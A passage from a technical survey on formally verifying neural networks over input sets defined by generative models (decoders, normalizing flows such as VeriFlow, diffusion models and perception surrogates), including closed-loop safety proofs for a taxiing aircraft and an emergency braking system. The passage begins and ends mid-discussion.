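| Encoding head, 192 latent variables | 3 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Encoding head, 392 latent variables | 4 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

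The decoders again show the conflict between realism and verification. The largest decoder produced the most realistic images, with an FID of 90 compared with 219 for the smallest (FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better), but the verifier couldn't prove any queries with that decoder.

All these runs used VeriNet, a general verifier based on linear programming, so the times don't show how ApproxLine's own segment method would compare. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite a result for GenProve, a later version of ApproxLine, which produced complete proofs for 23.8% of queries on a network with 64,000 activations (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*).

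Encoding heads also worked on larger networks. On a face classifier with 72,000 ReLUs and 128-by-128-pixel images, the verifier proved 95 or 96 of 100 queries in under two seconds each. On ResNet-18 classifiers for traffic signs and for rendered 3D objects, it proved 92 to 96, in two to five seconds each. Software also produced these changes of pose, by tilting or rescaling traffic signs pasted into city scenes and by rendering the 3D objects in Blender.

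The other two kinds of specification gave weaker results. Along an axis tied to an attribute, many inputs were provably safe for almost the whole range. Other axes allowed much smaller changes, and moving along some of them turned the object into a different class, so the network's classification should change. For regions with 32 latent variables, the largest $\epsilon$ at which any query succeeded was 0.01, where fewer than 10% did.

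The failure on regions limits what we can conclude from the segment results. A segment has no thickness, so the code of a real photograph of a half-turned head will almost never lie exactly on it. The proof covers the two end images, whose codes are the segment's endpoints. It covers a photograph of an intermediate pose only if it also holds for some distance around the segment, and the region results suggest that this distance is very small.

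### Can a network help to define its own test?

The codes come from the network's own features, so the network under test partly determines the set on which it is tested. Hanspal and Lomuscio raise this objection themselves. They reply that one can think of $F$ and $h$ together as an independent encoder, and of $h^{-1}$ as a lower-compute replacement for a decoder followed by $F$. The method then has the same structure as the usual one, which puts a decoder in front of the network.

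The structure is the same, but the encoder depends on the network being verified. If the network has learned to confuse men seen from the side with women, a photograph of a man from the side has features, and therefore a code, close to those of women. The straight line between the codes for his left-facing and right-facing images may pass far from that photograph's code, so the verifier can certify the line even though the network misclassifies the photograph. A separately trained encoder might also misplace the photograph, but it would be less likely to make the same mistake as the classifier.

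An extreme case makes the problem clearer. Imagine attaching a linear encoding head after the network's last ReLU, so that only linear steps remain between the code and the score. If the correct class leads by $s_1$ at one end of the segment and by $s_2$ at the other, it leads by

$$(1-\alpha)\,s_1 + \alpha\,s_2$$

in between, which is positive whenever both ends are. Every segment with two correctly classified ends would pass, even if the network misclassified every half-turned head in the world.

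The tested networks keep at least one activation layer, so their proofs aren't empty in this way. On the smaller face classifier, the verified rate was highest with one layer, which fits the concern. On the larger one it hardly changed, at 95, 96 and 96. A user can reduce the risk by attaching the head earlier, but the proofs are then slower and involve more latent variables. Attaching it very late can also fail because the last layers may have discarded the information the decoder needs to learn. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the original network may then need training together with the added parts, in which case the proof is about a modified network.

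### Measuring the specification

To check a segment, Hanspal and Lomuscio generate images with intermediate amounts of the change, encode them, and measure how far their codes lie from the line. They divide this distance by the square root of the number of latent variables to get the typical error per variable. With 64 variables, a distance of 2.4 gives an error of 0.3. This measurement would detect the man seen from the side if a picture of him were available.

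The distances were mostly low compared with those in an untrained latent space. They fell further when training encouraged the encoder and decoder to undo each other, and when a second network steered the path towards realistic images. But the paper reports the distances only in coarse bands, the lowest marked 0.3. The largest region radius for which any proofs succeeded was 0.01, and the bands don't show whether the intermediate codes come that close to the line. Better paths made no notable difference to the verification results.

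For an axis, they test whether changing one attribute also moves the latent variables tied to others. They divide the largest response among the wrong variables by the response of the right one, so a low ratio is good. Training with labels brought the ratio well below its usual value of about 1, but this became harder as the number of latent variables grew.

As another check, Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded each counterexample and ran the original network on the resulting picture. The network also failed on 85% of these pictures for traffic signs, 70% for Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and 34% for faces. A short search starting from the pictures that had not made the network fail raised the rates to 92%, 96% and 100%. For faces, this search typically needed about three steps, compared with 174 for a search from scratch. The counterexamples were therefore close to real failures, even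 for faces, where most of the first pictures didn't cause one.

### Paths defined by text

The method in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses no decoder and needs no training for each new kind of change. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns images and text into vectors of length 1 in a shared space. It classifies an image by finding the label text whose vector is closest.

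To describe a change, the user writes two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane. Yang and colleagues rotate the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane and leave the rest alone. After a rotation to angle $\varphi$, the lead of one label over another is

$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where the three constants come from the image and the texts. Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which the answer can change, without any bounds or branching. For one photograph of gyoza, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

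The calculation is this simple because it covers only the last step, comparing vectors. The image encoder isn't part of the proof, and there may be no image whose vector lies on the path. The premise is that photographs of increasingly triangular gyoza have vectors close to the path.

To test this, Yang and colleagues fitted paths to the vectors of generated image sequences and compared the share of each path that kept the original label. On average, this share differed between the text-based and fitted paths by 0 to 10 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the change. ExactLine, which joins the two end images with a straight line, differed from the fitted paths by 8 to 19 points. On real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the text-based paths differed by 27 points. The same vision-language model had put these photographs in order, so the fitted paths weren't fully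 independent of the model.

Yang and colleagues can widen the path by allowing the true vector to lie up to $\delta$ away from it. The answer is then certain only where the correct label leads every other label by more than $\delta$ times the distance between the two label vectors. They tried a range of values for $\delta$ but didn't measure how large it is for real images. They say measuring it would need further annotation and calibration.

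## Models of the whole input distribution

A user who verifies a network around one photograph has to repeat the work for the next. A generator trained on a whole class of images can avoid this because it needs no starting photograph. For example, the decoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on pictures of shoes turns a short list of normally distributed numbers into a new picture of a shoe. If a verifier proves a property for every value those numbers are likely to take, the proof covers every picture the decoder is likely to produce.

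### A decoder in front of the network

Software engineers often model a program's environment so that a verification tool doesn't waste effort on inputs that can't occur. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, carried this idea over to neural networks. Their method, DFV, trains a generator $g$ on unlabelled images, places it before the network $f$, and restates the property over the $d$ latent variables:

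$$\forall z \in [-c, c]^d:\; P(g(z)) \Rightarrow Q(f(g(z))).$$

Here $P$ is an optional condition on the image, which their experiments leave out.

The limit $c$ is necessary because verifiers need a bounded input set, while a normally distributed variable can take any value. Toledo and colleagues give $c = 5$ as an example and say that it covers 99.99994% of the distribution, which is the figure for one latent variable. The share falls with more variables because all of them must lie within the limit. At $c = 3$, the cube contains 99.5% of the codes with two latent variables but only 25% with 512. Because the codes follow a known distribution, a tool can also add up the probabilities of the boxes on which its proofs succeed. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* for limits on how fast a network's output changes.

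Toledo and colleagues tested DFV with three verifiers and four falsifiers, which search for counterexamples but can't prove that a property holds. They tested two networks. One classified Fashion-MNIST clothing images, and its 20 properties concerned the ranking of classes. For example, any image classified as a sneaker had to score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. The other network, DroNet, steers a drone from 200-by-200-pixel images and has more than 475,000 neurons. Its ten properties required it to steer nearly straight when it predicted a low risk of collision. The experiments used 93 generators, 91 of them for clothing.

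To measure how realistic a counterexample was, they passed it through a separate, larger VAE 100 times and averaged the structural similarity between the image and its reconstructions. A VAE usually reconstructs an image well if it resembles the training data and badly if it is noise. On the clothing network, the median similarity was below 0.1 without a generator and above 0.6 with one. The counterexamples found without a generator looked like noise, while many of those found with one resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

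The similarity score is an imperfect measure of realism, though, because counterexamples from DFV tended to score higher than the median real test image. The score is probably also higher for images that are easy to reconstruct. In a comparison of 90 VAEs, those with only one or two latent variables scored slightly higher than the rest, which Toledo and colleagues attribute to these VAEs producing less varied images.

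All seven tools could run on a deliberately tiny decoder with two latent variables and 24 hidden neurons. One verifier, nnenum, returned 25 proofs, whereas no verifier had proved any of the properties on the network alone. There were 20 properties, each run five times, so the 25 proofs must include repeats. They cover nearly everything this decoder generates, but images generated from only two variables leave out most of the variety in real clothing. Toledo and colleagues say further work must establish whether the generator is faithful before anyone relies on such proofs.

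The verifiers did not scale to DroNet, so only a falsifier ran on it, five times per property. The GAN (generative adversarial network) in the table is a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

| Generator before DroNet | Runs that found a counterexample (of 50) | Properties refuted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| VAE | 28 | 6 |
| GAN | 9 | 2 |

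The choice of generator changed the verification result for four properties. The GAN's images were sharper than the VAE's but contained fewer recognisable road features, so the eight properties that held may also hold on real roads, or they may fail on roads that the GAN does not generate.

### Correct distances over a range of positions

DFV checked only a weak requirement, ranking sandals above shirts, because its latent variables don't record what is in the picture. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) trained a decoder whose inputs are physical quantities, so the correct answer is known for every image it generates. (Generators of this kind can also replace the camera in a control loop.) The task was to estimate a car's distance from a lane marker. The decoder takes the distance $d$ and the car's yaw angle $\theta$, its heading relative to the marker, and draws a black-and-white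 image of 16 by 16 pixels. It learned from 10,000 labelled images made in AirSim, a driving simulator.

The property is that the network's estimate is within 25 centimetres of the truth:

$$\forall (d,\theta) \in B:\; |f(g(d,\theta)) - d| < 0.25,$$

where $B$ is one cell of a 20-by-20 grid. The grid covers distances from 0.37 to 3 metres on one side of the marker, and yaw angles from about −2 to 10 degrees. Serrano and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver that accepts smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid and works by splitting boxes until it reaches a chosen precision.

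dReal proved the property on 218 of the 400 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and left 126 undecided (32%). This took 208 hours in total, for a decoder with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an estimator with one. Yang and Rinard's mixed-integer solver got through 960,000 cells of a similar road problem in about 15 hours, so dReal's generality probably has a high price.

The counterexamples are more useful than those from DFV because each one specifies a position and an angle. An engineer can see from these values, without looking at any pictures, that the network fails close to the marker at negative yaw angles and near 3 metres at positive ones. The engineer could then collect more training images at those positions and angles.

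In a second experiment, some lane markers had a gap, and a learned latent variable $z$ controlled its width. dReal proved 89 of 242 cells, refuted 88 and left 65 undecided. The allowed error was now 0.5 metres, twice the width of the stated range of distances (0.75 to 1 metre), so a network that always answered "0.875 metres" would have passed every cell. The cells covered only $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1, which contains about 8% of the probability in a standard normal distribution, so the proofs give little information about the widest gaps.

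Serrano and colleagues call the result correctness "modulo" the decoder. The decoder's images had an average structural similarity of 0.823 to the simulator's images, which were themselves a substitute for images of a real road.

### A generator that can run backwards

A VAE decoder is also limited if the aim is to cover the likely inputs, because it provides no direct way to tell how likely a given image is, and its training doesn't ensure that unusual images get codes far from the centre. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) instead uses a flow, which is an invertible network $F$ that turns a list of random numbers into an image with the same number of pixel values. Every image therefore has exactly one code, $F^{-1}(x)$.

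The flow also gives each image a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume. If $p_B$ is the density of the random codes, the density of an image is

$$p_D(x) = p_B\big(F^{-1}(x)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial F^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $F^{-1}$ stretches or squeezes space near $x$. In most flows it varies with $x$, which makes the set of all high-density images hard to describe. VeriFlow uses only layers whose determinant is constant.

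The main building block is the additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part alone, and adds a function of it to the second:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1).$$

Subtracting $m(y_1)$ undoes the layer, even if $m$ itself has no inverse. For example, if $m(x_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, the layer maps $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 3)$, and subtracting 2 from the second coordinate recovers the original point. The layer preserves volume, so its Jacobian determinant is 1. If $m$ is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise affine (linear plus a constant on each of a finite number of regions), so ordinary verifiers can analyse it.

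A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so VeriFlow mixes the coordinates with an invertible affine layer before each coupling layer. It applies the inverse afterwards, so the determinants of the two affine layers cancel. A final affine layer may stretch the whole space by a constant factor.

### From a probability to a radius

Suppose a user wants a proof that covers the highest-density images that together make up 90% of what the flow generates. This set is called the upper density level set of probability $q = 0.9$. It contains every $x$ with $p_D(x) > t$, where the threshold $t$ is chosen so that the set has probability $q$.

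Let the $D$ codes follow independent Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak at zero and density $\tfrac12 e^{-|z_i|}$. Multiplying these densities gives

$$p_B(z) = 2^{-D} e^{-\lVert z \rVert_1}, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_1 = |z_1| + \dots + |z_D|.$$

The density of a code therefore depends only on its $\ell_1$ norm. Write $k$ for the constant determinant. For an image $x$ with code $z = F^{-1}(x)$,

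$$\log p_D(x) = -\lVert z \rVert_1 - D\log 2 + \log k.$$

Only the first term varies, so $p_D(x) > t$ holds exactly when $\lVert z \rVert_1 < r$ for some radius $r$. $F$ therefore maps an $\ell_1$ ball onto the level set. If the determinant varied, the last term would vary too, and an image whose code has a large norm could still have a high density because the flow contracted volume around it.

A generated image lies in the set exactly when its code $z$ lies in the ball. For the set to have probability $q$, the radius $r$ must satisfy $\Pr(\lVert z \rVert_1 < r) = q$, so $r(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of $\lVert z \rVert_1$.

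A verifier can take this ball as its input set without approximation. With one helper variable $a_i$ per code, the constraints

$$a_i \ge z_i, \qquad a_i \ge -z_i, \qquad a_1 + \dots + a_D \le r$$

describe it exactly, and all of them are linear. A normal distribution would give a round ball, which linear constraints can only approximate.

Abu Zaid and colleagues extend the result to any distribution of codes whose density depends only on the norm and falls as the norm grows. The user can then fit the distribution of the norm to the data, and $r(q)$ is the quantile of the fitted distribution.

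### A dense centre with almost no samples

For the Laplace distribution, the radius is easy to calculate. Each $|z_i|$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the norm is a sum of $D$ such variables and has a gamma distribution with mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{D}$. For $D = 2$,

$$\Pr(\lVert z \rVert_1 < r) = 1 - (1 + r)e^{-r},$$

which reaches 0.9 at $r = 3.89$. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and its flow has as many latent variables.

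| Latent variables | $r(0.1)$ | $r(0.9)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 3.89 |
| 784 | 748 | 820 |

In two dimensions, the 10% set is a small region around the centre. In 784 dimensions, the radius of the 10% set is only 9% smaller than that of the 90% set. Four fifths of all samples have a norm between 748 and 820, and a ball of radius 392, half the average norm, contains less than one sample in $10^{65}$. The density at the centre is about $10^{340}$ times the density at an average sample, but the volume near the centre is so small that samples almost never fall there.

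This makes $q$ easy to misread. With $q = 0.1$, the ball is nearly as large as before, and the 10% of samples inside it are the ones with unusually small codes. A user might choose this value expecting a small set of especially typical images and an easier proof. In the 2024 preprint of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues make this mistake when they describe an image from the 1% set as a "top 1% typical image". With a Laplace base and the 100 pixels of their scaled-down digits, that set has a radius of 78, while the average sample has a norm of 100.

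The ball also contains the centre, where almost no samples fall. If the network fails only on $F(0)$, a verifier will return that image as a counterexample for every $q$, although the flow would almost never generate it. Cutting out the centre would leave the shell between 739 and 831, which contains 90% of the samples, but the constraint "norm at least 739" isn't convex, so the verifier would have to split it into cases. The shell still contains strange codes, such as one with a value of 784 in a single coordinate and zero everywhere else.

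### What VeriFlow has verified

Before using a flow in a proof, Abu Zaid and colleagues check it against real images. Since the flow is invertible, they can compute the code of each held-out digit and compare the codes' norms with the distribution they assumed. For the flow trained on zeros, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0375, which is not statistically significant. The other digits gave similar results, though some did not meet the acceptance threshold.

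The assumed distribution failed other checks. If it were right, each coordinate of the codes would be positive as often as negative, and the codes would point in all directions equally. Only about half of the coordinates passed the first test, and the codes failed the second with a p-value of practically zero. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the level sets cover the real digits well but probably also contain images that are not digits. The codes of real digits seem to have the right lengths but occupy only some of the directions in the ball.

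If the norms don't match well enough, the user can recalibrate by choosing the radius so that the ball contains a share $q$ of the held-out images. This is an advantage over the VAEs of DFV. A decoder with a few latent variables produces a thin surface in pixel space, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. The flow's set has full dimension, so it can contain real images, and the user can check whether it contains a given image by running the flow backwards and adding up the absolute values of the result. However, the flow doesn't reduce the number of inputs to the verifier.

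In the AAAI version, Abu Zaid and colleagues use the flow to check what they call global robustness, which requires that, for every code $z$ in the ball, the classifier give $F(z)$ and every image $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of it the same label. A single proof would replace a separate local robustness query for each image of a zero in the dataset. The flow had one coupling block, and the classifier was a two-layer ReLU network with 91% accuracy. Marabou, which Wu and colleagues also used, proved the property for $\epsilon = 0.001$ in 3.7 seconds. Checking images one at a time took longer than this beyond about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the property was false, the break-even points were 23 and 7 images.

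These runs did not cover the whole level set. Marabou behaved erratically when the specification combined several networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the ball with a small box in the high-density region, containing less than 1% of the set. The box probably contains a far smaller share of the samples. With 784 independent codes, even a box wide enough to hold 90% of the values of each code contains only about one sample in $10^{36}$. The images checked one at a time also came from the box, so the speed comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the classifier is robust on 90%, or even 1%, of likely zeros. The flow also used a distribution with a lognormal norm instead of the Laplace. The density of that distribution falls to zero at the centre, so the exact level set would have been a shell rather than a ball.

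The preprint has a similar gap. On 10-by-10-pixel digits, it reports proofs for only part of the 1% set, because the faster of its two verifiers doesn't accept the shape of the full ball. Its counterexamples were more encouraging. For a property about the classifier's confidence, searching all possible images returned noise, while searching the flow's set returned recognisable sevens and eights.

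### Does high density mean realistic?

VeriFlow fits images better than MACow, an earlier flow with a constant determinant. On MNIST, its average negative log-likelihood was −2,389, compared with −1,251 for MACow (lower is better). A good fit means the flow gives real digits a high density, but it could still give other inputs an even higher density.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported this effect. Models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper also concludes that the effect would persist in any flow of the type it studied (Glow) with a constant determinant, whatever its weights, as long as the distribution of the codes is log-concave. This is directly relevant to VeriFlow because the Laplace distribution is log-concave. The lognormal version isn't,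 so the argument doesn't apply to it directly, but nothing suggests that it avoids the problem.

The empty centre offers a partial explanation. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that familiar images lie in the model's typical set, which contains nearly all of its samples but not necessarily the points of highest density. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of image gets codes half as large as usual. With 784 standard normal latent variables, such a code has a norm of about 14 instead of 28, and its density is about $e^{294}$ times that of a typical code, although the flow would practically never generate it. They therefore test whether likelihoods are close to their usual values, and flag those that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. The test detected the unfamiliar images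 in several of the hard cases, but not in all.

Later work has shown more clearly that simple images get high densities. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found that less complex images gather in the dense part of the latent space in five flow architectures, and concluded that the likelihood of these models is untrustworthy. According to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), images that compress better get higher likelihoods, and images of a single colour get the highest. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) shows that even sketches can get very high likelihoods from a flow called DenseFlow.

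Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can have a very high density in a region so thin that it holds almost no probability, and proposes accepting an image only if its density is high and its neighbourhood has enough dimensions. *Resultant* (2024) objects that complexity can't explain cases where familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex, and considers the underlying reasons unresolved. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds the ranking from simple to complex in many kinds of model, even those trained on a single image, so the training data alone are probably not responsible.

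A person can dismiss a nearly blank counterexample. The images that the set leaves out are a more serious problem, as they are with Wu and colleagues' generators. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* ranks the CIFAR-10 test images by density, and those with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas come first, while those with intricate detail come last. A proof for the densest 90% would therefore tend to leave out the most cluttered 10%. In a driving dataset, these could well be the crowded junctions where a mistake is most likely. Recalibration ensures that the ball contains 90% of the held-out images, but it does not affect which 90%.

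### Diffusion models

A diffusion model uses a network trained to predict the noise added to real images in small steps. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. Diffusion models produce far more convincing images than the small decoders used in this field, so they would seem the natural choice for defining an input set.

By 2026, diffusion models seem to have been used in this kind of analysis mainly with statistical guarantees. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses one to learn which states a moving system can be in at each moment, then calibrates a threshold on sample data. With confidence $1-\delta$, the predicted set misses at most a share $\alpha$ of the states at every time step, so $\alpha = 0.01$ still allows one state in a hundred to lie outside it. The paper models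 physical states, not camera images on which a second network must be correct. Tumlin and colleagues include a statistical mode in NNV3 for problems on which sound analysis is intractable, and a long chain of denoising steps would be an obvious candidate.

Verification is difficult because each step feeds the denoiser's output back into the denoiser. With 50 steps, the bounds must pass through 50 copies of the denoiser before they reach the network under test. A one-variable example shows how quickly they can loosen. Suppose each step subtracts a tenth of the predicted noise $n(x)$, and that $n(x) = x$. The true step is then $x \mapsto 0.9x$, which shrinks an interval of width 1 to a width of 0.005 after 50 steps. An interval method that treats $n(x)$ as independent of $x$ instead widens the interval by 10% at each step, to a width of 117 after 50 steps.

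Linear bounds would solve this example exactly, but a real denoiser is nonlinear, so every step adds some slack and the next step has to start from the enlarged set. The same problem arises in verifying control systems, where a controller's output also determines its next input. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods for neural controllers often had large errors of this kind. Later tools reduced them by tracking polynomials, called Taylor models, in place of plain sets. Those systems usually have a handful of state variables, whereas the starting noise for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries. The standard sampler also adds fresh noise after every step but the last, which makes 153,600 inputs over 50 steps, too many for branching to cover.

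Choosing the input set by density would not be safe either. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models assign the highest density and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

A developer could train a smaller generator to imitate the diffusion model in a single step, then verify the generator and the network together. Existing tools might handle this, but the proof would cover only the images that the smaller generator can produce.

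## Generators that replace the camera in a control loop

A verifier that checks one image at a time can't show that a vehicle is safe. An aircraft that makes a small steering error on one image may correct itself on the next, but a series of small errors in the same direction could take it off the runway. A safety proof has to cover the closed loop, in which each action changes the vehicle's state and therefore the next image.

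### One step of the loop

A perception surrogate is a generator that replaces the camera in this analysis. At step $t$ the vehicle is in a state $s_t$, such as a position and a heading. The surrogate $g$ draws an image from the state and a list of latent variables $z_t$, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. The controller $u$ turns the image into an action, and the equations of motion $D$ give the next state:

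$$s_{t+1} = D\big(s_t,\; u(g(s_t, z_t))\big), \qquad z_t \in Z.$$

The safety property concerns only the states (for example, the aircraft never leaves the runway), so nobody has to define it in terms of pixels.

A common way to analyse the loop divides the state space into rectangular cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the controller's possible actions over every state in the cell and every latent value in $Z$. The equations of motion then give a box that contains all possible next states, and every cell that this box touches counts as a possible successor. A cell is judged safe if no chain of successors leads from it to an unsafe cell. This verdict is sound for the surrogate because the boxes never leave out a possible next state. If a chain leads to an unsafe cell, the system may be unsafe or the boxes may be too large.

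### An aircraft taxiing down a runway

Katz and colleagues applied this analysis to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. A network estimates both from the image, and the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where the hats mark the network's estimates.

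The training images came from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. Katz and colleagues sampled 10,000 states, up to 11 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course, along a 200-metre stretch of runway. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. Two latent variables represent what the state leaves out, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view, which depends on how far the aircraft has travelled along the runway.

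Most verifiers at the time needed plain ReLU layers, but GANs produce better images with convolutional layers. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional GAN first, then distilled it by training a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its images. They also tried training the small network directly as a GAN, but it generated only the gaps between dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

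During training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1. The first verification runs showed that values near the limits often produced images with artefacts, so Katz and colleagues cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the square of latent values. Their recall metric, which measures how close the generated images come to the training images, worsened only slightly. However, they chose the final input set after seeing the verification results for the first one, and narrowing the range this way could hide a real failure if someone mistook an unusual but possible image for an artefact.

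The proof used 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. From any position on the runway, the aircraft stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near an edge of the runway and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also considered every starting position on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells has shrunk to a small region around the centreline and no longer changes, so the guarantee holds for all later times.

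### Errors that grow from step to step

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, identify two reasons why this analysis is loose.

The first is that it bounds the actions separately from the states. Within a cell, the aircraft pointing furthest left should get the strongest command to the right, but the analysis also combines the leftmost heading with the weakest correction. Cai and colleagues call this one-step error. They reduce it by composition, which includes the equations of motion in the function the verifier analyses, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly.

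Composition doesn't work with every tool. When the taxiing equations were added as a network layer, α,β-CROWN's first bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they included 90 degrees, where the tangent in those equations is infinite. Star sets from another tool, nnenum, were used instead, and the nonlinear equations were replaced with linear ones plus a bounded error.

The second reason is the rounding up to whole cells after every step, which they call multi-step error. They address it by unrolling, which joins two or three copies of the whole loop into one long network and rounds only at the end.

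| Taxiing aircraft | Earlier method | Composition | Composition and two-step unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final region around the centreline | 661 | 383 | 240 |

Rounding had a much worse effect in their other test, an emergency braking system in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the car's distance from the vehicle (up to 60 metres) and its speed (up to 30 metres per second). One network estimates the distance from the camera image and a second sets the brakes, 20 times per second. The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each covering 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

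In this model, a car loses at least 0.13 metres per second in every step, even without braking. A car almost 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second therefore stops within three steps and 3 centimetres. After one step, though, it may have rolled a centimetre into the next cell, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. Unless the car brakes hard, its speed is still above zero, so rounding resets the upper limit to 0.3. Each step of the analysis can therefore move the car up to 60 centimetres closer without slowing it down, and after about a hundred steps the analysis cannot rule out a crash. If the tool analyses two steps together, light braking is enough to bring the speed to zero before the rounding.

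Without unrolling, Cai and colleagues could prove nothing about the braking system. They proved 384 cells safe by unrolling two steps, and 2,669 by unrolling three. Simulations had found failures in another 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. The computation took 374 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), according to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett. Unrolling more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice.

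A slower controller was easier to verify because the car moves further in each step, so there are fewer roundings. With 10 control steps per second instead of 20, 7.4% of the cells remained open, and with 5 steps, 3.5% did. The slower controllers were slightly worse at braking. Simulations found 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 steps and 4.4% more at 5, so a developer who slowed a controller down to get a proof would give up some safety. Cai and colleagues also tested a larger system with transformer layers at 10 steps per second and left 7.8% of its cells open.

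These proofs cover very little variation in the image, something close to a single image for each distance. The generator has four latent variables, and Cai and colleagues let each range only between −0.01 and 0.01. If each variable had a standard normal distribution in training, about four in a billion draws fall within these limits. If each was uniform between −1 and 1, one in 100 million do.

### The generator as a competition problem

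Cai and Bak, with Ali Arjomandbigdeli, turned generators of this kind into a VNN-COMP benchmark called cGAN, short for conditional GAN. The generator in a conditional GAN takes a condition as input, which here is the distance to the car ahead. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each query specifies a small range for the distance and for each of four latent variables. For every image generated from these ranges, a second network's distance estimate must fall within a slightly wider range around the same central distance.

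The benchmark contains convolutional networks and vision transformers with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and uses images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Five of the seven tools in the 2025 competition entered it. The query covers a single image, with no action or motion. The network that estimates the distance is the GAN's discriminator, which was trained together with the generator. A proof therefore shows that the two networks agree, which is weaker than showing that a car's own vision system estimates the distance correctly.

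The LinearizeNN benchmark also uses the taxiing network. The network's inputs are the two state variables and the two latent variables. For each query, a verifier must check whether the controller's output stays close to a given linear formula within a small region. A tool that has such formulas for every region can use them in place of the network when it analyses the closed loop.

### One image for each state

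The ranges of ±0.8 and ±0.01 differ so much because nobody knows what a GAN's latent variables mean. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder. Akinwande and colleagues reject this approach but don't include it in their measurements.

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables from the world model, a network that has learned to produce the observations of an environment. Their decoder takes only the physical state and generates one image for each state, so all the variation in a set of images comes from the range of states.

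A separate decoder was trained for each of three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and controlling a pendulum. Training penalised pixel differences, with more weight on dark areas because the objects that matter are dark in these images. It also penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and original images, because a pole drawn a few pixels out of place hardly changes the pixel error but may change the action a lot. This second penalty fits the decoder to one controller, so a retrained controller may need a new decoder.

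The verifier followed star sets through 20 steps of the loop. Of the cells from which every test run reached the goal, it proved 85% for the pole and 93% for the pendulum. When a GAN with latent variables of ±0.8 replaced the decoder, it proved 76% for both. The comparison for the hill car is unusable because, according to the paper's text, the analysis with the GAN rejected every cell, while the published scores imply that it accepted every cell.

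A decoder that draws one image per state will differ from the camera, and Geng and colleagues measure how much this matters to the motion. They pick $k$ random starting states, run the loop from each one with the camera and again with the decoder, and record the largest distance between the two trajectories. They then apply conformal prediction, a statistical method that sorts these $k$ distances and takes the one with rank

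$$\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

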